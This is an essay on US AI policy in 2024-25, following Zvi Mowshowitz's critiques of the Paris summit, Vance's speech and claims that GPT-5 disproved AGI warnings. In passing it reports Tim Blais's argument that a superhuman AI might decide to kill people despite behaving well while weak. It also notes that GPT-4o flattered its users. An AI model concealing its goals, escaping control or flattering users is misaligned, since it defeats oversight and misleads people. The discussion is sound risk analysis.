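# Zvi Mowshowitz on the 2024–25 turn of US AI policy against safety

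## How US AI policy turned from safety, and the case for the turn

From 2023 to the end of 2024, the US government treated advanced AI largely as a technology whose dangers it had to manage. Donald Trump's administration put speed first within weeks of taking office in January 2025. It wanted American companies to build AI faster than any rival, with few rules. Public discussion also moved from caution about AI to enthusiasm for it. People in politics and technology call such a rapid change in what they find acceptable to say and support a "vibe shift". Some who welcomed it were accelerationists (often written e/acc), who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible with few or no restrictions. Some later said that events had proved the warnings about AI wrong.

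The American writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued through 2025 that the risks of AI had not changed even though the political mood had. He is a former trader and professional Magic: The Gathering player who writes a newsletter called Don't Worry About the Vase. His Substack page, thezvi, describes about five free posts a week, built around a very long weekly survey of AI news. The survey runs from everyday uses of chatbots to existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. He says that he avoids heavily political topics where he can, and that at his pace he cannot check every fact. *The Best of Don’t Worry About the Vase* recounts how the newsletter moved from the study of clear thinking to Covid and then to AI. He counts himself a member of the rationalist community, a loose movement devoted to reasoning well, and says he is not an effective altruist,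 though people often lump the two groups together. He does not favor regulation for its own sake, and the first goal of his small nonprofit, Balsa Research, is to repeal the Jones Act, a 1920 law that restricts shipping between American ports.

### The policy before the turn

Most of the AI safety policy Trump inherited was voluntary. In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, but no law enforced these voluntary commitments. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order that legally required any company training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a scale beyond the models of the day, to notify the government and hand over the results of its safety tests. The order gave officials no power to stop a release. The Commerce Department then set up the US AI Safety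 Institute (AISI) to test models with the companies' agreement.

Two days after Biden signed, the British government opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK government (2023) announced that the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed a declaration. The signatories wrote that frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, has "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", a passage that ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* singles out. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the organisers wanted a series of such meetings to produce a shared scientific account of the risks, give companies a place to present and improve their safety plans, and eventually lead to cooperation across geopolitical divides.

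At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the companies went further than they had at the White House. Sixteen signed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, including Mistral of France and Zhipu of China as well as the large American companies. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company agreed to publish, before the following summit in France, the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies chose their own thresholds, and nobody outside could enforce them.

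California's legislature tried to write something similar into law with SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and answer to the state's attorney general if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic, after amendments, judged that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September 2024, five weeks before the presidential election. He argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models would give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove as dangerous.

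### From the election to DeepSeek

The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order as a hindrance to innovation. Trump won on 5 November and revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. On 23 January he signed his own order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which made American dominance in AI the stated goal of policy. It required officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order, undo whatever hindered that goal, and write an action plan within 180 days.

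The Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, on the day of the inauguration. It came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek said the final training run of the underlying model cost about $5.6 million. Many people repeated that figure without mentioning that it excluded research, salaries and the purchase of chips. On 27 January shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell about 17 percent, wiping out nearly $600 billion of the company's value. Trump called r1 a wake-up call for American industry. A country with a long lead can give up some of it to test its models, but after r1 the American lead looked like a matter of months.

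### The Paris summit

The French government had by then renamed the third summit the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron hosted it in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as co-chair. It drew more than a thousand people from over a hundred countries, compared with about a hundred people at Bletchley, and Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, as Laura Caroli recounts in CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. Extreme risk was still discussed on the margins. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, describes companies presenting safety plans in hotels around the city, and a back room for discussing the International AI Safety Report, the scientific survey that governments had commissioned after Bletchley. Mowshowitz called the summit an anti-safety summit, and Anne Bouverot, who ran it for Macron, dismissed existential risk as "science fiction",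 according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*.

The closing statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, has six priorities:

- wider access to AI
- AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on work
- environmental sustainability
- international cooperation

The signatories welcomed a public-interest AI platform and planned a network of observatories to study jobs. On safety, they praised Bletchley and Seoul, "noted" the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". They didn't mention catastrophic harm, biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and they asked nothing more of the companies that had signed at Seoul. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, called the omission of catastrophic risk "negligence of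 an unprecedented magnitude". Transformer, which had leaked a draft the week before, found that the final text was identical.

The Canadian list has 58 countries, including China, India and Japan, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission, while CSIS counts 61 signatories. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, and their reasons seem to have been nearly opposite. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the British minister Twycross (2025) wrote that Britain agreed with much of the text and had signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. But she said her government found too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on the "harder questions around national security".

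The US government gave no reasons, as the Law Gazette noted, so the available explanations are second-hand. CSIS passes on reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. RUSI cites a Times report that they had demanded a text without existential risk, environmental impact or the United Nations. The published statement omits existential risk but mentions the UN and the environment several times. It isn't clear that the omission was due to the Americans, given what Bouverot thought of existential risk. France decided to retreat from Bletchley's agenda before the US did.

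### Vance's argument

Vice President JD Vance spoke on the second day, giving his first foreign address in office. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) summarises his announced aims as making American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, keeping AI free of ideological bias, and ensuring that workers gain from it. The case for those aims rests on several claims, some of which can be accepted without the others.

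Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He credited America's open regulatory environment for its investment, and expected more than half of the roughly $700 billion that the world would spend on AI in 2028 to go to the United States. His counterexample was the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which loads small firms with compliance costs and has led some to block European users. A stronger version of his argument is that officials hear about the people a product harms, but not about the graduate student who never starts a company because compliance is too expensive. Officials who answer only for the visible losses will therefore write too many rules, and write them before anyone knows which uses of AI matter, even though they could add a rule once a specific harm appears. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets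 the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech on roughly these grounds, as a defence of "permissionless innovation", the doctrine that people may try new things without first proving them safe. This reasoning works for harms that a government can repair afterwards, but Bletchley's signatories had worried about harms that it can't.

Vance then asked who was demanding the rules. Very often, he said, it was "the people who already have an incumbent advantage in the market". He was worried about regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Complying with a licensing system costs about the same whether a company has fifty employees or fifty thousand, so a large company can sincerely believe in the risks, favour licensing, and still gain from it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, had asked the US Senate in May 2023 for a federal agency to license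 the most powerful models. SB 1047 fits the pattern badly, because three of the largest developers fought it. But Vance carefully said only that governments "ought to ask" who benefits when an incumbent requests safety regulation, not that they should refuse the request.

He was far less careful about jobs, saying that AI "is not going to replace human beings" and then that it never would. He argued that the most immediate uses in law, medicine and manufacturing almost all supplement people's work, that medical AI needs data from doctors and nurses, and that the whole industry needs people to build power plants and chip factories. He expected wages to rise and some jobs that companies had moved abroad to return, and he promised workers a say in major policy decisions. Past industrial revolutions support his expectation about wages, since they raised output per worker and, in time, pay. But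 evidence about immediate uses doesn't show that AI will never replace people. His argument also leaves out what the companies said they were building, artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, was predicting systems better than all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks by 2030 at the latest, perhaps as early as 2026.

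Vance's remaining claim was about rivals. He said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and that building would win it. He did not name China, but he spoke of authoritarian regimes that had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence, and he told other governments that a partnership with such a regime meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He ended with the sword of Lafayette, the French general of the American Revolution, which he had held in Paris the day before. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands and tools of liberty in the right ones. The strongest version of this argument is that if one country slows down and its rivals do not, the dangerous technology still arrives, slightly later, and belongs to someone else. DeepSeek had made that easy to believe three weeks earlier. The argument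 depends on rivals not slowing down, and the speech does not discuss whether they might agree to slow down together, although China had signed at Bletchley and signed again in Paris.

Much of Vance's speech was about censorship. He mocked image generators that had drawn George Washington as black, and attacked the EU's Digital Services Act for policing "so-called misinformation". Neither that law nor the GDPR deals with the catastrophic risks discussed at the Bletchley summit, so some of what he rejected as safety was a separate dispute about censorship. Near the end he conceded that safety concerns do not all "go out the window", but said that "focus matters".

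### A supporter who wanted the testing to continue

American business welcomed the speech. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift". Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, also approved, though he does not want the industry deregulated. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025) welcomed the summit as a chance to remove existential risk from policy permanently.

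MacCarthy starts his argument in March 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in the training of giant models. That May, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He says politicians were embarrassed to endorse such "science-fiction fears" but afraid to dismiss them. They settled on "AI safety", a phrase loose enough to cover the risks they took seriously while also placating the "doomers", a dismissive name for people who think advanced AI may cause catastrophe. The British and American safety institutes did useful work, including joint tests of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, but their name led many to think they were mainly concerned with extinction. He therefore approved when Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, days after the Paris summit.

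He wanted to replace the old agenda with one very different from Vance's. He listed dangers that must be managed in the model itself, before it reaches users: amateurs making chemical or biological weapons, disinformation, and new kinds of cyberattack. He also included algorithmic bias, which he hoped the renamed institute would not drop. He regretted that the US and the UK had not signed the Paris statement, because their signatures would have made the demotion of existential risk final. He called the news from Paris "a refocus on assessing and mitigating genuine AI risks".

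That is hard to find in the statement itself, which covers bioweapons and cyberattacks no more than it covers extinction. Ó hÉigeartaigh left the summit with the impression that even present-day harms had received little attention. MacCarthy also assumes, rather than shows, that loss of control is far-fetched, and argues from there about what the worry crowds out. His practical point holds despite both objections, because a government that considers extinction a fantasy can still have good reason to test frontier models before their public release. But someone had to do the testing, and when his article appeared on 24 February, nobody knew whether the US AI Safety Institute would survive Trump's review.

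## Mowshowitz's reading of the Paris summit and Vance's speech

In *AI #89*, his newsletter for the week of Trump's election, Mowshowitz did not treat the result as a disaster for AI safety. He expected Trump to revoke Biden's order and didn't know what would replace it. He thought Trump would build power plants and try to beat China, but would pay little attention to AI and have few officials who understood it. He had mostly seen people make the safety case for Trump by arguing that staying ahead of China mattered more than safety. He compared this to a monkey so anxious to reach a banana first that it won't slow down to avoid poisoning the banana. He thought a better argument was that Trump and Vance could act decisively and had changed their minds before, so they might change them again once the dangers became clearer.

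He expanded on this about a week after the vote in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi's POV*. He saw a higher chance of catastrophe under Trump than under Kamala Harris, but also more ways for things to go very well. He expected Harris to continue Biden's policy, which covered some of the basics, and doubted that she would react strongly enough to something as big as AGI. He thought Trump might reissue most of Biden's order without the parts Republicans called woke, and then act fast when it mattered. His precedent was Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program to speed up Covid vaccines, which he thought outweighed nearly all the other differences between Trump's first term and a Clinton presidency. He also thought an AI bill might pass more easily under a Republican president, because Democrats would vote for it, while Republicans would have opposed the same bill from Democrats.

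Mowshowitz's nightmare for AI policy had two parts. Republicans might come to associate any effort to make AI safe with woke politics and oppose all of it. They might also accept the view, which he attributed to the investor Marc Andreessen, that nothing open can be dangerous. (An open model is one that anyone can download, so its developer can't take it back.) Vance had already come close to both positions, so Mowshowitz's hopes required him to change his mind. A reader's comment under *AI #89* reproduces Vance's posts from March 2024, in which he called left-wing bias one of the biggest risks of AI, wrote that "the solution is open source", and refused to hand out favors just because "tech people are complaining about safety".

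Others were even more hopeful. *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, published in policy analyst Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued that Trump and his party were far better placed than the Democrats to take major AI risks seriously. Later in November, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #91* that he and Ball still disagreed on fundamentals but that Ball's practical proposals for the new administration were mostly excellent.

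By late January Mowshowitz was looking for good signs in small things. Trump's order of 23 January named "human flourishing" among its goals. In *AI #101*, Mowshowitz took this as a term of art for a future that still has value for people, which requires that they survive and probably that they stay in control. When a reporter asked Trump about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, he answered that there are always risks and that "it could be the rabbit that gets away". Mowshowitz called this excellent news, assuming he had understood it. He also wrote that Trump was in thrall to people who wanted only to beat China. The phrase and the muddled answer were thin evidence, and Vance's speech two weeks later gave him much more.

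### Why he rejected the Paris statement and the American refusal

In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Mowshowitz describes the meeting as "centrally coordination against AI Safety". He had read the leaked draft of the closing statement and judged it worse than nothing, because without a new statement the warning governments signed at Bletchley would have stood. Instead they wrote about market concentration, jobs and linguistic diversity. He thought they were tearing down a foundation for cooperation that they would need later.

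The draft did mention the companies' earlier commitments, contrary to what Mowshowitz said. But it asked for nothing further, so his main complaint stands.

Mowshowitz thought the British government had refused to sign for the right reason, which was its objection that the text neglected national security. The Americans, in his account, first demanded that the organizers remove mentions of existential risk, then refused to sign anyway because the remaining language sounded like diversity politics. In his view, a refusal on Britain's grounds would have put pressure on the next host to do better on safety, while the American refusal only gave that host a reason to drop the talk of inclusion.

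Mowshowitz bases his account of the American demands mainly on posts by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is second-hand, like the press reports. He also blames the French, who he says used the summit to raise money and promote Mistral, their national AI company. He calls the French government "completely regulatorily captured" by Mistral, and repeats the observation that Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder, used to work with Macron. That connection is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't establish who wrote what.

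### His replies to Vance

Mowshowitz's first complaint is that Vance assumed AI was not dangerous in itself. Near the end of the speech, in the passage about Lafayette's sword, Vance referred to "things that could be conceived as dangerous, like AI", but he treated the danger as depending on who holds the weapon. Mowshowitz thinks a machine more capable than people could be dangerous no matter who builds it, and Vance did not argue against that possibility.

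The post on Paris also mostly takes the danger for granted, but two weeks earlier Mowshowitz had endorsed a short argument for it by the writer Tim Blais. Blais argues that something much smarter than people could kill them if it decided to, and that people themselves are proof that smarter creatures are sometimes willing to kill less intelligent ones. A system's good behavior while it is weak is little evidence of how it will behave once it is strong. He concludes that anyone who wants to build such a system must show that it is safe. This is a good argument about the burden of proof, but it gives no probability, whereas Mowshowitz writes in the Paris post that the American plan "probably gets everyone killed". Mowshowitz also says that Vance opposed precautions "of any kind", although Vance had conceded that some safety concerns remain.

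Vance suspects that large companies want safety rules to hold back smaller rivals. Mowshowitz calls this a lie. He says that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon have consistently and vehemently opposed every relevant regulation and are even more hostile in private. Anthropic and Elon Musk, he says, have offered lukewarm support at best and hardly count as Big Tech.

The public record on SB 1047 mostly supports Mowshowitz, since three of the five companies he names fought the bill and Anthropic's support was cautious. "Consistently" is too strong, though, because Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. SB 1047 is also an imperfect test of Vance's theory, because its cost threshold would have burdened the largest developers and spared most of their small competitors. A selfish incumbent would oppose such a bill but might still welcome a license that every startup had to buy.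 But most of the rules that safety advocates wanted resembled SB 1047, and the capture argument fails against those rules.

Nobody outside the companies can check Mowshowitz's claim about what they say in private. He makes it "based on everything I know" and names no meeting or person. His charge that Vance lied is weaker still, since it requires that Vance knew better, and Vance seems to have believed his own claim for some time. In another passage of the reader's comment under *AI #89*, Vance, then a senator, tells a hearing that chief executives of large technology companies very often came to warn of terrible dangers and ask for quick regulation, and that he worried the rules would benefit them.

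Mowshowitz has his own capture theory, that Andreessen and his allies are "seemingly puppeting the administration". His evidence is that Vance repeated their arguments, but Vance would likely have done the same if he simply agreed with them.

Vance said that AI would never replace human beings. Mowshowitz calls this an article of faith that Vance holds because the alternative would be inconvenient. He writes that translators are already losing work to AI. He grants that AI is probably creating more jobs than it destroys for now, but argues that no law of economics guarantees this will continue and that Vance proposed nothing to help ensure it does.

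Mowshowitz explains the economics behind this reply in *AI #101*, where he discusses a paper by Matthew Barnett for the research group Epoch. Economists often answer fears of mass unemployment with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if machines do everything better than people, their time is limited, so it makes sense to use them where their lead is greatest and leave some other work to people. Mowshowitz accepts this but points out that it only guarantees a wage above zero, which may be less than a person needs to live on. Companies can keep making more AGIs, and each one adds to the labor that people compete with. Barnett put the chance that wages fall below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Some work might survive because the law protects it or because customers prefer a person. This analysis assumes that AGI can replace all human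 labor, which Vance denied.

In his last reply, Mowshowitz accepts Vance's goal for the sake of argument. If the administration really meant to do whatever it takes to beat China, he writes, he would at least understand it. But the government was putting tariffs on steel and aluminum, which builders of data centers and power plants need, and threatening tariffs on AI chips. It had restricted solar and wind power on federal land when AI companies were short of electricity, and it was making immigration harder when those companies were recruiting researchers worldwide. It was also quarreling with its allies. In his November interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he had already named tariffs on chips and limits on immigration among the ways Trump might damage American AI.

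Someone who favors a race could accept every item on that list and ask for better trade and energy policy, so the inconsistency matters more as evidence about officials' motives than as an argument against racing. By Mowshowitz's account, officials had told safety advocates that even asking companies to report their largest training runs would mean losing to China. But the government already taxes its own steel for other reasons, so it could probably tolerate a reporting requirement too.

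He also disputes the description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma and says the AI companies are in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual restraint collapses without enforcement. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can hunt hares alone. Each prefers the stag if confident that the other will stay, so they mainly need trust. He thinks DeepSeek's success caused a panic because everyone took it as proof that someone had already defected, although the company had not fully caught up and was short of chips. Which game they are in depends on how dangerous superintelligence is. If building it first is likely to kill the winner too, both sides are better off waiting, and they are in a stag hunt. If the danger is small and the winner gains a lasting advantage, Vance's reasoning holds.

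### A milder reading of the same speech

Peter Wildeford, an AI analyst and forecaster, shares many of these worries but came away much less alarmed. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, he writes that Vance was "right about a lot". He agrees that democracies should keep the most powerful systems under their control, that the US should work with allies and guard its chips against theft, and that AI should be free of ideological bias. He also agrees that Europe regulates technology too heavily, and warns that it is hard to write good rules in advance. But he thought Vance underestimated AI by comparing it to the steam engine.

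Mowshowitz and Wildeford object to the same two claims in Vance's speech. Wildeford finds no solid evidence for the promise that AI won't replace people, and asks what the plan is to prevent that. He also says Vance is wrong to treat the push for safety as mainly a Big Tech conspiracy, because Big Tech lobbies hard against regulation. Like Mowshowitz, he was glad that the US and Britain had not signed the summit statement.

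Wildeford and Mowshowitz differ over how much to infer from one speech. Wildeford treats it as the opening position of a government that had yet to write its action plan. Mowshowitz writes that Vance "could not be more clear that he intends" to follow a path that kills everyone. Wildeford's reading fits the speech better, since Vance said little about catastrophic risk either way. But Mowshowitz was also reacting to David Sacks, who ran AI policy in the White House and had called the speech brilliant, and to what he was hearing from others, that people in power were determined to go full speed ahead. He was still highly confident that some officials disagreed, and he hoped that Vance, whom he considers very smart, would change his mind.

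### Whether safety advocates had brought this on themselves

Some critics argued at length that if the people in power had stopped listening, perhaps those who warned them had gone about it badly. They said the "doomers" had inspired entrepreneurs to found OpenAI and its rivals by insisting that superintelligence was possible and enormously powerful, and were now repeating the mistake with governments. A US government that came to believe the warnings would develop AI for the military, the critics argued, because it had never regulated a powerful new technology to a halt. They also said that advocates of slower development could not explain why it would be more careful. Advocates reply that they want time mainly for research on how to control such systems, which can accumulate whether or not governments grow wiser.

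Mowshowitz was less worried than these critics about a government project. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said that one American project would be clearly better than three to five companies racing each other, though far from the best outcome. If such a project began and nobody could stop it, he would expect safety-minded people to do some good by joining. But he thought it was risky to promise to join beforehand, since governments might start a race precisely because they expect its opponents to help once it is under way.

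Other critics said advocates had spoken too soon, citing mainly the pause letter of March 2023. Mowshowitz conceded that the letter had been a big mistake. Its signatories asked for their most drastic remedy while the models were still fairly weak, and opponents could later point out that development had continued and nothing terrible had happened.

Mowshowitz also criticized his own side, saying in the interview that many people in the movement assumed Democratic values were correct and Republican ones obviously wrong, which left them badly placed to work with a Republican government. He advised against supporting bills on bias and similar harms merely to win allies, because he did not expect those allies to return the favor.

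But Mowshowitz rejected the advice to wait. After Paris, he wrote that events had vindicated the strategy of getting regulation done while it was still possible. Before the election, in *AI #88* at the end of October 2024, he had warned that after the veto of SB 1047 advocates needed to act soon, or they would get European-style laws that burdened ordinary uses of AI and did nothing about the worst dangers. He wanted to hurry because he thought governments that do nothing in calm times will act after a disaster, with poor information, few skilled officials and no habit of working together. He had argued similarly in January that a public unable to discuss the problem realistically will choose in haste and anger, and will probably choose harsher rules than it needed.

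"Vindicated" is too strong a word for what the events show. They confirm that the window could close, which was a reason to hurry, but not whether hurrying helped to close it. His case depends on Trump winning and DeepSeek frightening Washington whatever the advocates did, and both assumptions are easy to believe. It also depends on early rules lasting. Biden's order was the kind of rule that acting early could produce, and Trump revoked it on his first day. SB 1047 would have been harder to undo, since a president can't revoke a state law by signing an order, but a Democratic governor vetoed it before Trump was elected.

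The critics rely on guesses at least as large. They must assume that without the early warnings, nobody else would have founded a company like OpenAI, or that someone would have done it only much later, even though the technology's commercial value was becoming obvious. Those who wanted advocates to wait must also assume that officials in 2025 would have listened to people who had kept quiet in 2023. That seems doubtful, because Vance objected in Paris to large companies, European regulators and left-wing bias, and none of these objections depended on the pause letter. The letter may have done more damage among people like MacCarthy, who cared about testing and found talk of extinction embarrassing.

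One of Mowshowitz's proposals depends much less on such guesses. He wanted the government at least to require transparency, gather information and hire people who understood AI, so that it could still step in later if AGI turned out to be close. If AGI was decades away, these steps would have done little harm.

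## Whether events had proved the warnings wrong

Even modest preparation makes sense only if AGI might come soon and might be dangerous. During 2025, people in and around the White House began saying that events were evidence against both ideas.

### What the critics said had failed

David Sacks, a technology investor who co-hosts the All-In Podcast, granted in an episode from the end of May, *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel*, that people have legitimate concerns about AI, but accused Anthropic of always choosing the most sensational version of them. His example was bioweapons. He said the company had shown an AI output, he thought from its own model Claude, that a terrorist could supposedly use. According to Sacks, this interested Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and led to the Bletchley summit, but the output was later "discredited". Sacks allowed that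 someone might one day use AI to make a bioweapon and called it legitimate to worry about a superintelligence beyond human control, but said that people were hyping such concerns "to a level that there's simply no evidence for".

Mowshowitz summarized Sacks's remarks as a claim that the broader fears voiced at Bletchley had been discredited. Sacks said only that one alarming demonstration had not held up. He named neither the test nor the person who disproved it, which makes his account hard to check. Even if he was right, the other risks in the Bletchley declaration didn't depend on that demonstration.

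In June Sacks wrote on X that DeepSeek had caught the "AI Doomers" off guard. He said they had claimed that the United States was years ahead, that China's leaders cared little about AI and would put stability first, and that China would slow down if America did. Mowshowitz's best reply is to the last claim. He points out that America never slowed down, so nobody has found out what China would have done. His reply about the American lead is weaker. He says that China narrowed the gap somewhat, as one would expect of a country copying the leader, but anyone who had promised a lead of years was probably wrong.

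OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and Sacks published his fullest statement two days later. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces the whole post. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote, because they had assumed a "rapid take-off". In that scenario, the lab with the best model uses it to do AI research, so its next model improves faster than its rivals' models. Its lead keeps growing, and it soon has a superintelligence that no other lab can match.

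Sacks said the opposite was happening. The leading models scored about the same on tests, and companies kept overtaking one another with new releases, which he said shouldn't be possible once one of them has taken off. Models were also specializing in coding, mathematics or a certain personality, whereas under the theory, one model would be best at everything.

He called the situation "Goldilocks". Five American companies were competing hard, and he expected open models to offer 80 to 90 percent of the best models' capability at 10 to 20 percent of the cost. He thought the most likely dystopia was a government allying with a dominant company to censor and control people, which strong competitors make harder. He added that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own goals. People had to prompt them heavily, check the output and repeat, so he thought predictions of mass job loss were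 as overhyped as AGI. He also praised "strong improvement" across the leading companies and warned twice that the situation might change.

The economist Tyler Cowen, who co-writes Marginal Revolution, endorsed the post. He was pleased with GPT-5 but thought it counted against the more extreme scenarios, both utopian and destructive.

Others drew a stronger conclusion from GPT-5. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's methods, made the technical case in a New York Times essay. For years the labs had relied on scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Marcus pointed out that the "scaling laws" behind this strategy are patterns in past results and may not continue to hold. OpenAI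 had spent billions of dollars and nearly three years on GPT-5, he wrote, yet within hours critics had caught it failing simple math questions and giving absurd answers to old riddles. He concluded that GPT-5 "shows decisively that scaling has lost steam" and that AGI by 2027 now looked remote.

### The dispute over GPT-5

Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had botched the launch of GPT-5 and overhyped the model. In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, he argued that people were underrating it in August because of the same kinds of mistakes that had made them overrate DeepSeek's r1 in January.

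People had thought r1 much cheaper than it was, and now they assumed that GPT-5 had cost far more than it did. DeepSeek had offered a clean app in which users could watch the model reason, while ChatGPT's users ran into usage limits and missing features, and many were angry at losing GPT-4o, an older model that flattered them. R1 had also been well timed, whereas GPT-5 arrived after OpenAI's o1 and o3 had already delivered most of the gains from step-by-step reasoning, so its own gains looked small. Enthusiasts for open models promoted r1 and later disparaged OpenAI. Investors had panicked over r1 in January, but they did not share the disappointment with GPT-5, and Mowshowitz took their calm as a hint that nothing much had gone wrong.

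He thought the name did the most damage, because people expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The name also covered at least three models: a fast one, a slower one called Thinking and an expensive one called Pro. The software meant to choose between fast and slow answers failed for part of the first day, which made the product seem much dumber than it was. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted the researcher Ethan Mollick's point that a person who asked "GPT-5" a question might get the best AI available or one of the worst, sometimes within one conversation. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the model first at its highest setting and below the older GPT-4.1 at its lowest.

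In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mowshowitz cited a graph by the research group METR as evidence that progress was continuing. It plots the length of the programming and research tasks that AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. GPT-5 was "right on track". OpenAI had released only one notable model between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but several between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users had received the second improvement more gradually. Dean Ball, who had just left the White House after working on its AI plan, thought that models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* also blames the botched launch and "selective amnesia" for the talk that progress had stalled.

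Some AI progress had also been faster than forecasters expected. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked in 2022 how likely this was by 2025, experts in the field said 8.6 percent and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction, said 2.3 percent. Both groups also underestimated progress on three standard tests of AI models.

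This evidence is enough to reject the idea that progress had stalled, though the GPT-5 launch did provide some evidence against AGI arriving very soon. Mowshowitz himself wrote that the model was not a large increase in basic intelligence, and that people should assign less probability to the fastest scenarios.

His dispute with Marcus was largely about whether OpenAI had scaled up GPT-5 at all. The journalist Shakeel Hashim objected that GPT-5 was not a much larger model than GPT-4, and was probably smaller than GPT-4.5, so it couldn't show that scaling had failed. Sam Altman said OpenAI could have built another giant model but lacked the chips to serve everyone who would want it. Marcus replied that GPT-5 was surely larger than GPT-4, and that if OpenAI had given up on scaling, that was even more reason to think scaling was no longer worthwhile.

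Mowshowitz agrees with Marcus that simply making models larger was yielding less improvement for its cost, but says that o1 and o3 had already made this clear. The labs had moved on to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. So Marcus could be right about size but wrong about the pace of progress. Mowshowitz says that critics wrote the riddles to resemble famous ones but have different answers. Such riddles expose a real weakness, but they provide little evidence of how the model handles ordinary questions.

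### What a quiet year can show

Mowshowitz also argues that even if GPT-5 had been as bad as its critics said, a risk expected within some years doesn't go away because one of those years was calm. He imagines someone who hears in 1906 that the danger of a great-power war is growing and declares in 1911 that the warning has failed, and another who hears in November 2019 that Covid is probably coming and calls it a false alarm in February 2020 because nobody they know has it.

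These comparisons persuade largely through hindsight, and plenty of warnings never come true, but the reasoning holds without the comparisons. If someone gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within ten years, spread evenly over the decade, and the first year passes without it, the chance for the remaining nine is still about 47 percent. A disappointing model should lower the figure further, but GPT-5 would have "effectively proven" such a person wrong only if it showed that AGI would not arrive in the later years either.

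Almost nobody had thought AGI likely by 2025. Mowshowitz's own guess, which he said he held loosely, was 2031. He was willing to rule out AGI in 2026 and to bet heavily against 2027, but he thought it a big mistake to be nearly certain either that AGI would not come within five years or that it would come within fifteen. He agreed that Krishnan was being reasonable if "imminent" meant the next six months or a year, but objected that officials then made policy as though AGI were decades away.

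Marcus's own forecast supports Mowshowitz's argument. Peter Wildeford asked Marcus on X about someone who expects AGI in 4 to 15 years, and Marcus answered that they might agree on 8 to 15. Mowshowitz found that range highly reasonable and also "crazy soon". A government that expected AGI in that period, from about 2033 to 2040, would have good reason to start preparing, because research and legislation both take years. Marcus's essay gave no such dates, and Mowshowitz doubted that its readers would have guessed them.

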